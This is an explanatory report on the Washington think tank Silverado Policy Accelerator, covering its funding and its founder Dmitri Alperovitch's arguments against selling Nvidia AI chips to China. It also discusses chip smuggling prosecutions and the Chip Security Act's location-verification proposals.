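# Silverado Policy Accelerator and US-China technology competition

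## What Silverado is and how it works on policy

Silverado Policy Accelerator is a small nonprofit think tank in Washington, D.C. Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, and Maureen Hinman, a former trade official, launched it in February 2021 to work on American competitiveness against strategic rivals, especially China. It describes itself as bipartisan and divides its work into four areas: national security, trade and industrial security, energy and resource security, and cybersecurity and AI.

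On AI, Silverado wants the United States to keep China from getting the advanced chips that train and run AI models, and the machines that make those chips. It also wants to stop China from dominating the market for older, cheaper chips. Alperovitch (2026), in *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch*, put this to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party as two commands, "don't arm the enemy" and "don't create another Strait of Hormuz". The first covers export controls (rules that forbid selling certain goods or technology abroad without a government licence), along with smuggling, rented computing power and the copying of American models. The second refers to the narrow sea lane out of the Persian Gulf through which much of the world's oil passes. It is largely meant to protect the first, because Alperovitch worries that if China dominated the market for older chips, it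 could cut off supply to punish Washington for its controls on advanced ones.

### The people

While working at the antivirus company McAfee, Alperovitch helped expose state-backed hacking campaigns. He co-founded CrowdStrike in 2011 and was its chief technology officer until 2020. In The Record's *CrowdStrike co-founder Dmitri Alperovitch on his new policy accelerator*, an interview from within a month of Silverado's launch, he called Silverado "CrowdStrike 2.0". He reasoned that a company could unmask foreign hackers, but a full solution needed government policy, which he could not pursue inside a commercial firm.

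The policies he asked for in that interview concerned cybersecurity rather than chips. He wanted the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to defend other civilian agencies directly. He also wanted identity checks on large cryptocurrency transfers to stop ransomware, and simple measures of speed that company boards could use to judge their own security.

Most of the senior staff came from government trade offices. Chief executive Sarah Stewart worked from 2013 to 2018 at the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates American trade agreements, and then led Amazon's policy work on trade and export controls (Silverado Policy Accelerator, *Sarah Stewart*). Hinman was a USTR director for environment and natural resources (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Maureen Hinman*). Mahnaz Khan and John Corrigan, both vice presidents for policy, also worked at USTR, Khan as director for South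 Asia (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Mahnaz Khan*) and Corrigan as a senior economist (Silverado Policy Accelerator, *John Corrigan*). Andrew David, who runs research, came from the US International Trade Commission (Silverado Policy Accelerator, *Andrew David Joins Silverado*, 2022). Silverado's work on semiconductors probably draws so much on customs data and tariff law because these staff are trade negotiators and economists rather than chip engineers.

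### The accelerator method

Alperovitch calls the model "a venture capital approach for policy ideas". Silverado presents it as a four-step loop. Staff do research, turn the findings into a proposal, bring officials, companies and partner countries together to find common ground, and then push for implementation.

Alperovitch thinks other think tanks give up at the second step. A recommendation that "the government" act leaves open which agency should do it, under what authority, whether by statute or executive order, and who will object. He told The Record that some institutes avoid this work for fear of losing their nonprofit status and others because of who funds them. Silverado has a Strategic Council of outside advisers, whose co-chairs at the launch were David Petraeus, a former CIA director, and Malcolm Turnbull, a former Australian prime minister. According to Silverado, the council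 tests ideas and helps choose between statute, regulation and executive action.

Silverado also chooses ideas inside the Overton window, the range of proposals that politicians will entertain at a given moment. A national law on reporting data breaches was not near the top of Alperovitch's own list in 2021, but he took it up because both parties wanted one. He set aside a cyber version of the National Transportation Safety Board, the agency that investigates plane crashes, because he saw no political will for it. But in May 2021 President Biden ordered the creation of such a body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, and Alperovitch became one of its founding members.

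Silverado's day-to-day policy work uses ordinary channels. Alperovitch testifies in Congress, and staff write to agencies. In April 2024, Silverado submitted written comments to USTR on supply chain resilience, and Stewart testified at the agency's hearing a month later (Silverado Policy Accelerator, *Silverado Submits Comments to USTR on Promoting Supply Chain Resilience*, 2024). Silverado also publishes reports based on trade data, and Alperovitch hosts its podcast, *Geopolitics Decanted*.

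Silverado also holds an annual summit. Silverado Policy Accelerator's *The 4th Annual Silverado Summit* advertised three days in Virginia in spring 2026 with senior officials and Fortune 500 executives. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer defended the president's tariffs on stage, according to USTR's *Ambassador Greer at the Silverado Policy Accelerator Summit* (2026).

The last route is through seats on government advisory boards. Hachette Book Group's *Dmitri Alperovitch* lists the Homeland Security Advisory Council and the Cyber Safety Review Board, and earlier work as a special adviser to the Department of Defense. Alperovitch was the review board's acting deputy chair for its inquiry into the 2023 Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service. 21st Century China Center's *Dmitri Alperovitch* still lists the board seat as current, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the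 members of all its advisory committees in January 2025.

### Money and disclosure

American charities file a yearly tax return, Form 990. For 2022, Intellispect's *Silverado Policy Accelerator Inc* lists revenue of about $1.4 million and ten employees. Siviq, which reproduces the 2024 return field by field, lists revenue of $3,121,842, spending of $2,690,862 and eleven employees. The founders each worked 15 hours a week without pay, and Stewart earned $225,000.

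Silverado spent $1.14 million on events in 2024 and about $849,000 on research and writing. The higher spending on events is surprising for an organisation that puts research first in its model, but it fits Alperovitch's complaint that think-tank reports sit on shelves.

Silverado reported only $4,909 of lobbying, but this may not reflect all of its policy work. For charities, tax law counts attempts to influence specific legislation as lobbying, but not comments on regulations or testimony that a committee has requested in writing.

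Silverado's funders are mostly unknown. Charities report their large donors to the tax authorities, but the public copy omits the names, and Silverado's description of itself mentions no funders. Cause IQ's *Silverado Policy Accelerator*, however, lists a grant of $1,380,000 from the American Endowment Foundation, which exactly equals the total contributions Silverado received in 2022.

That foundation sponsors donor-advised funds. A donor gives money to the sponsor, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later recommends which charities should receive the money. The sponsor legally owns the money and makes the grant, so the grant is recorded under its name. Impala's *American Endowment Foundation* puts the sponsor's spending at $1.36 billion in 2024, nearly all of it grants, so the sponsor's name reveals almost nothing about who funded any particular grant. Silverado's 2022 money may have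 come from one donor or several, who may or may not have had a stake in chip policy.

In May 2023, Cause IQ also logged a second grant from the foundation, for $1,513,542, but did not give the grant's year. That is more than the contributions Silverado reported for any year up to 2022, so the two sets of records do not match, and it would be rash to add the grants together.

Alperovitch's outside interests are also unclear. He told The Record in 2021 that he sat on "a bunch of boards" but named none of them, and he said that Silverado has no commercial stake in its causes. Under Silverado's conflict-of-interest policy, directors and officers receive a list each year of the vendors and other parties it has dealt with, and must disclose any interest to the board. These disclosures are not public. As the return describes it, the policy deals with Silverado's own transactions, so it may not cover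 a director whose private investments rise or fall with the export controls he recommends. It is unclear whether Alperovitch has any such investments.

The return also reports a "family or business relationship" between Alperovitch and Hinman, who hold two of the four board seats, but does not specify which kind. It lists $56,175 of income from "policy consulting" without naming a client.

The Silverado Policy Accelerator Action Fund is a separate body with the tax status of a social welfare organisation, which allows unlimited lobbying. Judging by its filings, it is a shell. Siviq's *Silverado Policy Accelerator Action Fund* lists $100 in assets and no spending for 2020, with Alperovitch as president and Stewart as treasurer.

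### *World on the Brink*

Alperovitch sets out his views most fully in *World on the Brink* (2024), written with the journalist Garrett Graff. They argue that the United States and China are already in a second cold war, and that it could become open war over Taiwan, much as the first could have over West Berlin. Their strategy is to keep deterring any Chinese attempt to take the island for as long as necessary, while the United States extends its lead in chips and other key technologies, strengthens its alliances and relies less on Chinese supplies.

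Silverado announced that its 2024 summit would use the book's title as its theme. That year, it also spent $52,500 on "book writing" and received $42,500 in publication revenue, though its tax return doesn't link either amount to a specific title.

The argument on chips relies heavily on a comparison with the Cold War. In his 2026 testimony, Alperovitch likened selling China advanced AI chips to selling the Soviets rockets during the space race. The comparison fits the military stakes but is weaker on the economics, because the United States and the Soviet Union traded very little, while American chip companies had a large Chinese business to lose.

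### Chips, machines and the controls so far

A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries up to billions of components. The industry grades chips in nanometres (billionths of a metre). The figure once measured a chip's smallest features, and a smaller number implies a more powerful chip. The most advanced chips went from 65 nanometres in 2005 to 3 in 2022, according to *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

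AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, H200 and Blackwell, are processors built for the calculations that AI models need. They supply compute, the processing power used to train and run those models. Alperovitch regards compute as the one input that decides the race. Foundational chips, also called legacy or mature chips, are made with older manufacturing processes of 28 nanometres or larger and are used in cars, appliances and weapons.

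Both kinds depend on chipmaking equipment, above all lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, while the older method, DUV lithography, uses deep ultraviolet. Some steps and machines have only a few suppliers, in countries such as the Netherlands and Japan, which is why Washington can hope to control the trade.

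The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. The main steps have been these:

- **October 2022.** BIS required licences to send China advanced AI chips and the equipment to make advanced chips, and reviewed applications under a "presumption of denial". It also restricted the help that Americans may give to Chinese production of advanced chips, and widened the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology.
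- **October 2023.** Two more rules tightened both halves. They caught the slower chips that Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2022 limits.
- **December 2024.** BIS added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and more types of equipment. It also put 140 more entities on its list of restricted buyers.
- **January to May 2025.** The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. The Trump administration announced its repeal before companies had to comply.
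- **April to August 2025.** The government demanded licences for the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China, then agreed to grant them in return for 15 percent of the revenue.
- **January 2026.** BIS opened the more powerful H200 to case-by-case approval.

By April 2026 the push for tighter rules had moved to Congress, where Alperovitch endorsed three bills: the AI Overwatch Act on chip exports, the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment and the Chip Security Act on tracing chips after sale.

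### What would count as influence

The best evidence that Silverado changed a policy would be a rule, committee report or sponsor's statement that credits Silverado's work as a source. Bill text that adopts a proposal distinctive to Silverado, after Silverado published it, would be nearly as good. A match between Silverado's position and later policy is weak evidence, because many other people in Washington held the same position.

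The 2022 rule shows how many groups can influence policy. BIS officials told GAO that they began work that spring and drew on information from the National Security Council, public comments from 2018, Energy Department scientists, companies and an advisory committee of industry and government members. Six other departments reviewed the drafts. No think tank appears in that account. BIS also put its three main rules of 2022 and 2023 into effect before the public comment period had ended, partly to prevent stockpiling, so outside groups that commented could hope to affect only the next revision.

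Access is even weaker evidence. Greer's appearance at the summit shows that Silverado can attract a cabinet-level official, but he used the time to promote a tariff programme the administration already had. Alperovitch's claims fall in between. He told The Record that he and a congressional cyber commission were part of a push to let CISA hunt for intruders on other agencies' networks. That power became law, but his account is only one participant's view of a joint effort.

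When a policy that Silverado backed is adopted, that is even weaker evidence of influence than it would be for another think tank. Silverado picks ideas because they are close to being adopted, so it will back successful ones fairly often, whether or not it helped.

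## The case against selling AI chips to China

Alperovitch thinks the United States should not license any advanced AI chips for sale to China. His first argument to the House select committee in April 2026 was that the two countries are limited by computing power rather than by talent, data or money, so the one with more computing power will probably build the better AI. China cannot yet make enough good chips to catch up, which gives Washington a chokepoint.

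He sees the issue as urgent because he expects AI systems to reach a point, called recursive self-improvement, where they meaningfully speed up their own development. The country that gets there first would gain a compounding advantage that "may never be closed". If so, even a brief lead in chips could decide the competition permanently.

He then rules out selling to Chinese companies that look civilian. Chinese law lets the state compel any company in the country to help its military and intelligence services, so the army could end up using chips in a private company's data centre. US regulations already forbid Americans to support Chinese military intelligence, and he argues that any sale of advanced chips to a Chinese company risks providing such support.

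Some of Alperovitch's evidence is weak. He quotes Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who complained of "the embargo on high-end chips" and said his company needed twice the computing power of foreign rivals to get the same results. Alperovitch blames the doubling on a lack of access to the best technology, but Liang blamed weaker model designs and training methods in the 2024 interview where he gave that figure. Liang saw chips as very important, but he thought a lack of know-how was holding China back too.

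Alperovitch told the committee that the Pentagon had designated Tencent, the Chinese internet company, a military end user, meaning a buyer the US government treats as serving a foreign military. He wants a ban on selling such buyers any electronics. But his footnote cites a different list, the Pentagon's register of "Chinese military companies", which mainly restricts what the Pentagon itself may buy. BIS decides who counts as a military end user for export controls, and being on the Pentagon's register does not by itself block a sale. The testimony also gives no example of Beijing commandeering a company's chips, though a state preparing for war could do so without precedent.

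This whole argument is about rivalry between states. Alperovitch says he is not an "AI doomer" (someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe), and he does not discuss in his testimony whether the winner could control a self-improving system. Someone who worries mainly about losing control of AI could accept his conclusion, but would need different reasons.

### The H200 decision

On the morning of 8 December 2025, a federal prosecutor in Texas announced an operation against a network accused of smuggling $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, including H200s. That afternoon, President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China. Alperovitch called the decision "a disaster" in *EMERGENCY POD*, a ChinaTalk podcast episode recorded soon afterwards.

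His main objection was military. He said Chinese agencies cannot put classified data on a public cloud in Malaysia, but they can take over chips that a private company has installed in China. He also said chips were scarce, and that US agencies had told him they could not get enough to run their own AI. The H200 also contains high-bandwidth memory, which the United States had banned from export to China when sold separately, so the sale undercut an existing control. He thought the United States was getting nothing in return. He said he could have understood a trade for rare earths, but China had not asked for the chips.

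Alperovitch compared the decision to selling supercomputers to the Soviet Union in the 1970s, which he said no one had even considered. But Control Data, an American manufacturer, applied to sell the Soviets its powerful Cyber 76, and the Carter administration refused in 1977 after a public row. The company had already sold a weaker machine to a nuclear research institute at Dubna, north of Moscow. American policy in the Cold War was therefore closer to Trump's policy of grading computers by power than to the blanket ban Alperovitch wants.

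The sales went ahead slowly. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, the company Alperovitch had singled out. The chips had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China so that the US government could collect a 25 percent tariff.

Then Beijing held up the trade because it wanted to depend less on American technology. By early November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong waiting to enter the mainland. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received only about 10,000.

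On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them in the quarter ending 25 October. Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) points out that the halt came a day after new US export rules and a week after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace".

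Huang was back in the job by 3 December, when he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that the committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

Alperovitch had predicted Beijing's response in the podcast, saying China would restrict H200 imports to protect demand for chips from Huawei, its leading AI chip designer. He also expected the US to follow the H200 with more concessions, starting with Blackwell, and compute to "flow into China". Neither has happened on the scale he feared, though US policy had little to do with that.

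Beijing's restraint also counts against his claim to Congress that China "will do whatever it takes to close the gap". A government that expected compute to determine within a few years which country would lead this century would probably not leave 600,000 good processors in storage. Perhaps Chinese leaders think they have time to build their own chip industry, or are counting on the chips that Chinese companies smuggle in or rent abroad.

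### The "addiction" dispute

Nvidia and parts of the administration argued for the sales. Huang said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News. In his view, American technology stays the world standard as long as developers everywhere build on it, and export controls push China to develop a substitute. Lutnick said on television in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued that selling China chips a step behind the best would take market share from Huawei without giving up the American lead.

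Alperovitch rejected the lock-in argument on ChinaTalk, saying "Chips aren't cocaine." The argument rests mostly on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, which many AI developers use to write their code. He said the big American companies were already leaving CUDA, and that the two best models of the time, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, had reportedly been trained on chips designed by Amazon and Google. He said that companies had switched in months, and that Chinese ones would move to Huawei "in days or weeks" once its chips caught up, because AI can rewrite the code.

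He makes switching chips sound too easy. Google had been designing AI chips for about a decade by then, and both Google and Amazon had strong reasons to help Anthropic use theirs. By contrast, the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia for the training. AI coding tools have improved a lot since then, so switching is presumably easier now, but "days or weeks" to switch the training of a leading model is still a guess.

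Alperovitch also replied that China would pay for Huawei's development no matter what Washington sold, and events have supported this view. Sacks's plan could work only if Beijing let Nvidia compete, but Sacks himself said within days of the decision that China was rejecting the chips because it wanted semiconductor independence.

He also replied, less convincingly, that if restrictions only spur rivals to innovate, Nvidia should give CUDA to its competitor AMD. But the dispute is about selling chips, and Nvidia readily sells them to Google and Amazon, which are both building alternatives.

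The Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, has published a more conditional case. On this view, loosening the controls may be right if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is not imminent. A lead in compute is most valuable if something decisive happens while it lasts. Otherwise, the controls will have cost American companies years of revenue and given Chinese buyers a reason to help Huawei improve.

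Part of Alperovitch's case holds even if superintelligence is far off. The Chinese military could use the chips in the meantime, and Chinese carmakers and energy companies could use them to compete with American ones. But these are ordinary harms, which a government could weigh against the revenue from sales and the risk that refusing them would speed up Huawei's progress. Refusing every licence is much easier to justify if self-improving AI is close.

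### The size of the gap

Individual Chinese chips are not very far behind Nvidia's H200. Nvidia rates the H200 at about 990 trillion calculations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic often used for training. Huawei's 910C, its main AI chip when Trump made his decision, performs roughly 800 trillion and moves data to and from memory about two-thirds as fast. But Huawei's published plans include no chip that fully matches the H200 until the Ascend 960, due in late 2027, and Nvidia has already moved on to its newer Blackwell chips.

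China's bigger problem is the number of chips it can make. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main chip, the 910C, in 2026. So the H200s waiting in Hong Kong have more computing power than that entire planned output.

Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, cited an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States and its allies had about 13 times as much compute as China in late 2025. He said it was unclear who would lead in five to fifteen years if the sales went through, and Alperovitch answered that it would be China.

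By a rough calculation, the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong could increase China's stock of AI computing power by more than half. The research group Epoch AI put the world's stock at the end of 2025 at a little over 15 million H100-equivalents. If the 13-to-1 ratio describes that stock, China had about 1.1 million. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so adding 600,000 would cut the ratio to about 8 to 1. China would still be a long way from the lead that Alperovitch predicted, and would need years of such sales or much higher output from Huawei to reach it.

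The gap between the models is smaller than the gap in compute. Alperovitch said in December 2025 that the leading Chinese models were "at most 12 months behind". Epoch AI has estimated an average lag of seven months since 2023, and the best Chinese models were still some months behind in late 2026. A 13-fold advantage in compute has therefore produced a lead of well under a year, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that "it all comes down to compute". Smuggled and rented chips and Chinese copying of American models may partly explain why the lead is so small. A lead of a few months could still be decisive if AI began to improve itself quickly, so his argument depends mostly on that premise.

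He was wrong to say on the podcast that DeepSeek built its model on H100s, "which, until recently, were not restricted". The United States has required a licence to sell the H100 to China since 2022. DeepSeek said in its December 2024 technical report that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. These were H100s with slower links between chips, and Nvidia could legally sell them to China until October 2023.

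A US official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek also had large numbers of H100s. If so, it got them despite the controls. DeepSeek's use of H800s would have supported Alperovitch's argument better, because it shows what a Chinese lab could do with chips that Washington had judged weak enough to sell.

### Two bills that still allow sales

Alperovitch told Congress that there should be no licences to export advanced AI chips to China, "period". But he has backed two bills that would let some sales continue.

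The GAIN AI Act would make chip companies offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other adversaries. Alperovitch called it the "ultimate 'America First' act" on ChinaTalk, and acknowledged that it would not cut China off. The Senate passed it in 2025, but the final version of that year's defence bill omitted it. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia lobbied for its removal with White House support.

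Senator Jim Banks, the bill's sponsor, says the administration put the bill's core principles into the January 2026 rule on the H200. If he is right, a weaker form of the idea is already in force as part of a policy that Alperovitch opposes.

Banks also leads the Senate version of the AI Overwatch Act. According to his press release, reprinted in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), the bill would ban sales of the most advanced AI chips to countries of concern for 18 months. Less advanced chips, such as the H200, would need individual licences. Before granting one, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the export would not reduce American supply, break existing rules on who may use the chips and for what, or help unauthorised parties use the chips remotely.

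Faisal reports that Congress would also get 30 days to block such a licence. If that works as it does for foreign arms sales, the president could veto the objection, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override the veto.

Alperovitch told the committee that the bill "offers a sound framework" for ending licences, and praised its notice to Congress, its safeguards against military use and its protection of American supply. But Banks says the bill writes the H200 rule's existing controls into law, so Alperovitch has endorsed a bill that would give a legal basis to the kind of sale he called a disaster. He probably sees it as the most he can get. The bill would at least keep Blackwell chips from China for a while and make each H200 licence harder to grant, and endorsing it fits Silverado's habit of backing ideas that politicians are ready to adopt. But the ban would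 last only 18 months, which fits badly with his argument unless he expects the race to be over by then or Congress to renew it.

The AI Overwatch Act is close to passing. Banks got it into the Senate's defence bill in July 2026, along with measures on chipmaking equipment and on tracing chips after sale. Beijing objected that the three measures together threatened global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. As of 4 December, Congress had not released or passed the final defence bill.

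The government has moved both toward and away from what Silverado asked for. Alperovitch wanted no licences, but the administration approved ten buyers. Decisions in Beijing and at Nvidia then stalled the trade, and there is no sign that Silverado influenced them.

Congress has moved closer to his position, but little evidence links the shift to him. The Senate had already passed the GAIN AI Act when he praised it on the podcast, and Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business supported it too. The AI Overwatch Act was already before Congress when he endorsed it. His testimony may have helped persuade members of the House committee that invited him, but in his announcement, Banks credits Trump's policy and Banks's own earlier bill, and does not mention Silverado.

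## Smuggled chips, rented computing power and copied models

A ban on selling chips to China achieves little if the chips get there anyway. Silverado first studied this problem with exports to Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and 37 partners restricted exports to Russia of chips and other goods that could help its military. Russia stopped publishing import statistics, so Silverado's staff looked for another way to find out what was still getting in.

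### What customs data can reveal

When goods cross a border legally, the exporting and importing countries each keep a record. *Russia Shifting Import Sources Amid U.S. and Allied Export Restrictions* (David, Stewart and colleagues, 2023) uses the exporters' records, known as mirror data, from 98 economies that accounted for 99 percent of exports to Russia in 2021.

Rerouting appears in trade data as a sudden change in who sells what to whom. Armenia, for example, sent 96 percent of its chip exports to Russia in the first ten months of 2022. It has no large chip factories, so most of those chips presumably came from other countries.

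In April 2022, Russia's total imports were 43 percent below their usual prewar level, but they had recovered by September. Chip imports recovered less. The controls had reduced the chip trade but not stopped it, and in November 2022 China and Hong Kong sent Russia chips worth 55 percent of what the whole world had sent in a typical month before the war.

These figures cannot show what the chips were for. The customs category covers every integrated circuit, from a cheap washing machine controller to a powerful processor, and the records do not identify the final user. Dollar values can also mislead, because a middleman's markup raises them just as a larger shipment would. If the paperwork is false, the method does not work at all. David and colleagues could not tell from public data whether Russians were stripping chips out of imported appliances, as some officials suspected.

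KSE Institute's *Challenges of export controls enforcement* (2024) came closer to showing end use by examining almost 2,800 foreign components from destroyed or captured Russian equipment. It estimated that in the first ten months of 2023 Russia imported more than $22 billion worth of components critical to its military industry.

AI chips are even harder to follow this way. They usually travel inside servers, which customs officers count as computers. The countries smugglers pass through are also building their own data centres, so a jump in Malaysia's server imports could come from smuggling or ordinary construction. The evidence on China therefore comes mainly from prosecutions.

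### The smuggling cases

Alperovitch told Congress in April 2026 that prosecutors had recently exposed "billions of dollars in illicitly exported Nvidia chips". He relied on three smuggling cases, which were at different legal stages.

In November 2025, the Justice Department charged four people with using a front company in Florida to export Nvidia chips illegally. It alleges that they sent 400 A100s, a model from 2020, to Chinese buyers through Southeast Asia and received nearly $4 million from China.

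Operation Gatekeeper, announced in December 2025 on the day of the H200 decision, involved much more money. A Texas businessman and his company exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, and received more than $50 million from China. Both had pleaded guilty that October. Prosecutors also charged two other people, but those charges were still unproven when the operation was announced.

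The largest case concerns Super Micro Computer, an American server maker. In March 2026, prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against one of its co-founders, its general manager in Taiwan and a third man. They allege that the three diverted AI servers to China through a front company in Southeast Asia, in a scheme that produced about $2.5 billion in sales since 2024. When Alperovitch testified a month later, no court had tested those claims.

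The Super Micro indictment accounts for about 94 percent of the money in the three cases, so the claim of "billions" depends on an allegation. Alperovitch describes the $2.5 billion in one place as the value of servers diverted to China and in another as the operation's sales, which may not be the same amount. His list includes a jury conviction of a former Google engineer who stole more than 2,000 pages about the company's AI chips and systems, but that case involved theft of trade secrets, not smuggling.

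Still, smuggling is clearly happening. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." The scale is much less certain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

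### Civil penalties

Criminal cases are slow and need proof beyond reasonable doubt. Alperovitch wants BIS to rely more on civil penalties, which need less evidence. A company could pay a fine, lose its right to export, or lose its government contracts. The government could also name it publicly as a violator.

Much of this power already exists. BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal transaction, and in 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over sales to Huawei. He mainly complains that the government uses the power too little.

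Heavier civil penalties would probably deter established companies, which have contracts and reputations to lose, and push them to check their buyers more carefully. They would be less effective against front companies, whose owners can abandon them and start new ones. A lower standard of proof also makes it easier to punish a seller that a buyer deceived.

Even an honest seller may not know where its chips went. Senators questioned Huang about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that, according to reports, may have diverted chips to China. Huang (2026) wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia was still investigating.

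### Checking where a chip is

Location verification is a technical check of roughly where a chip is after it is sold. Alperovitch calls it "the most promising near-term tool" against smuggling, and published his own proposal for it on X on 16 July 2025. He testified that chip designers could easily adopt his method without adding a GPS receiver or any communications function to the chip.

The Chip Security Act would put checks of this kind into law. A bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced it in the House in May 2025 (Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025)). A revised draft from 15 July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), offers four ways to comply:

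- regular audits at the place where the chips are supposed to be;
- regular certification by an American company that controls the chips;
- "ping-based" verification through a trusted server;
- any other method that the Commerce Department finds reliable enough.

In a ping check, a server at a known location sends the chip a message and times how long the reply takes to arrive. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so in 10 milliseconds a signal can cover at most 2,000 kilometres. Since it has to go out and back, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server.

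Whether locating a chip to within 1,000 kilometres is good enough depends on where the server is. No part of mainland China is within that distance of Singapore, so a fast reply to a server there would show that the chip was not in mainland China. Part of the Chinese province of Yunnan is within 1,000 kilometres of Bangkok, so a server in Bangkok would need a faster reply to rule China out.

A slow reply proves very little about where the chip is, because indirect cable routes and busy networks also add delay. The chip could be in China or nearby on a bad connection. The check also depends on knowing which chip replied. Normally the chip would sign its reply with a secret key stored inside it, but anyone who copied the key could have another machine reply instead. Even a perfect result would not show who was using the chip, so a Chinese company could rent it without affecting the result.

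In practice, location verification is accurate to within about 20 miles at best, according to a figure from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is precise enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in.

### The dispute over the Chip Security Act

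In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

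Nvidia's actions since then support his account. On 30 November 2026, it said it would require neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips and uses communication delays and other server data to assess whether they are where they should be. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts.

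This weakens one objection in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, that location methods are untested at scale. The centre also warns that adversaries could fake some kinds of location data. Fleet Intelligence does not resolve that concern, because it runs at companies that have agreed to install it. A smuggler would more likely keep the chip offline, so investigators would know that it was missing but not where it had gone.

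That could still be useful. Alperovitch describes the bill as an investigative tool rather than a way to disable chips, and a buyer whose chips all stopped reporting a month after delivery would be an obvious place to start. But BIS would need enough investigators to follow up.

The costs are uncertain. Nvidia's software is free, and a ping check needs little hardware beyond the trusted servers. But under the July 2025 draft, the Commerce Department would have one year both to impose the first requirements and to study the costs and security risks of adding stronger ones, so the first requirements could be imposed before the study was finished. Hoefer (2025) argued in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that the bill was not yet viable and might do more harm than good.

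Another risk is that foreign customers will stop trusting American chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that buyers in Asia, the Middle East and Europe may look for suppliers whose products are subject to less American oversight. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, though Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The summons suggests that even the proposal caused diplomatic friction.

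Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* replies that delay checks can confirm a chip's location without monitoring what the customer does. The draft also says it should not be read as requiring a kill switch or special tracking hardware. These points address an engineer's concerns well, but may not persuade a government that distrusts Washington. For now, such a government would struggle to find equally good chips elsewhere.

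Some people who share the bill's aim have criticized its wording. Shao (2026), in a note for a New York University law journal, calls the language ambiguous and the enforcement weak. Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 allows "periodic" inspections without requiring surprise ones, so a company could move incriminating goods before the inspectors came.

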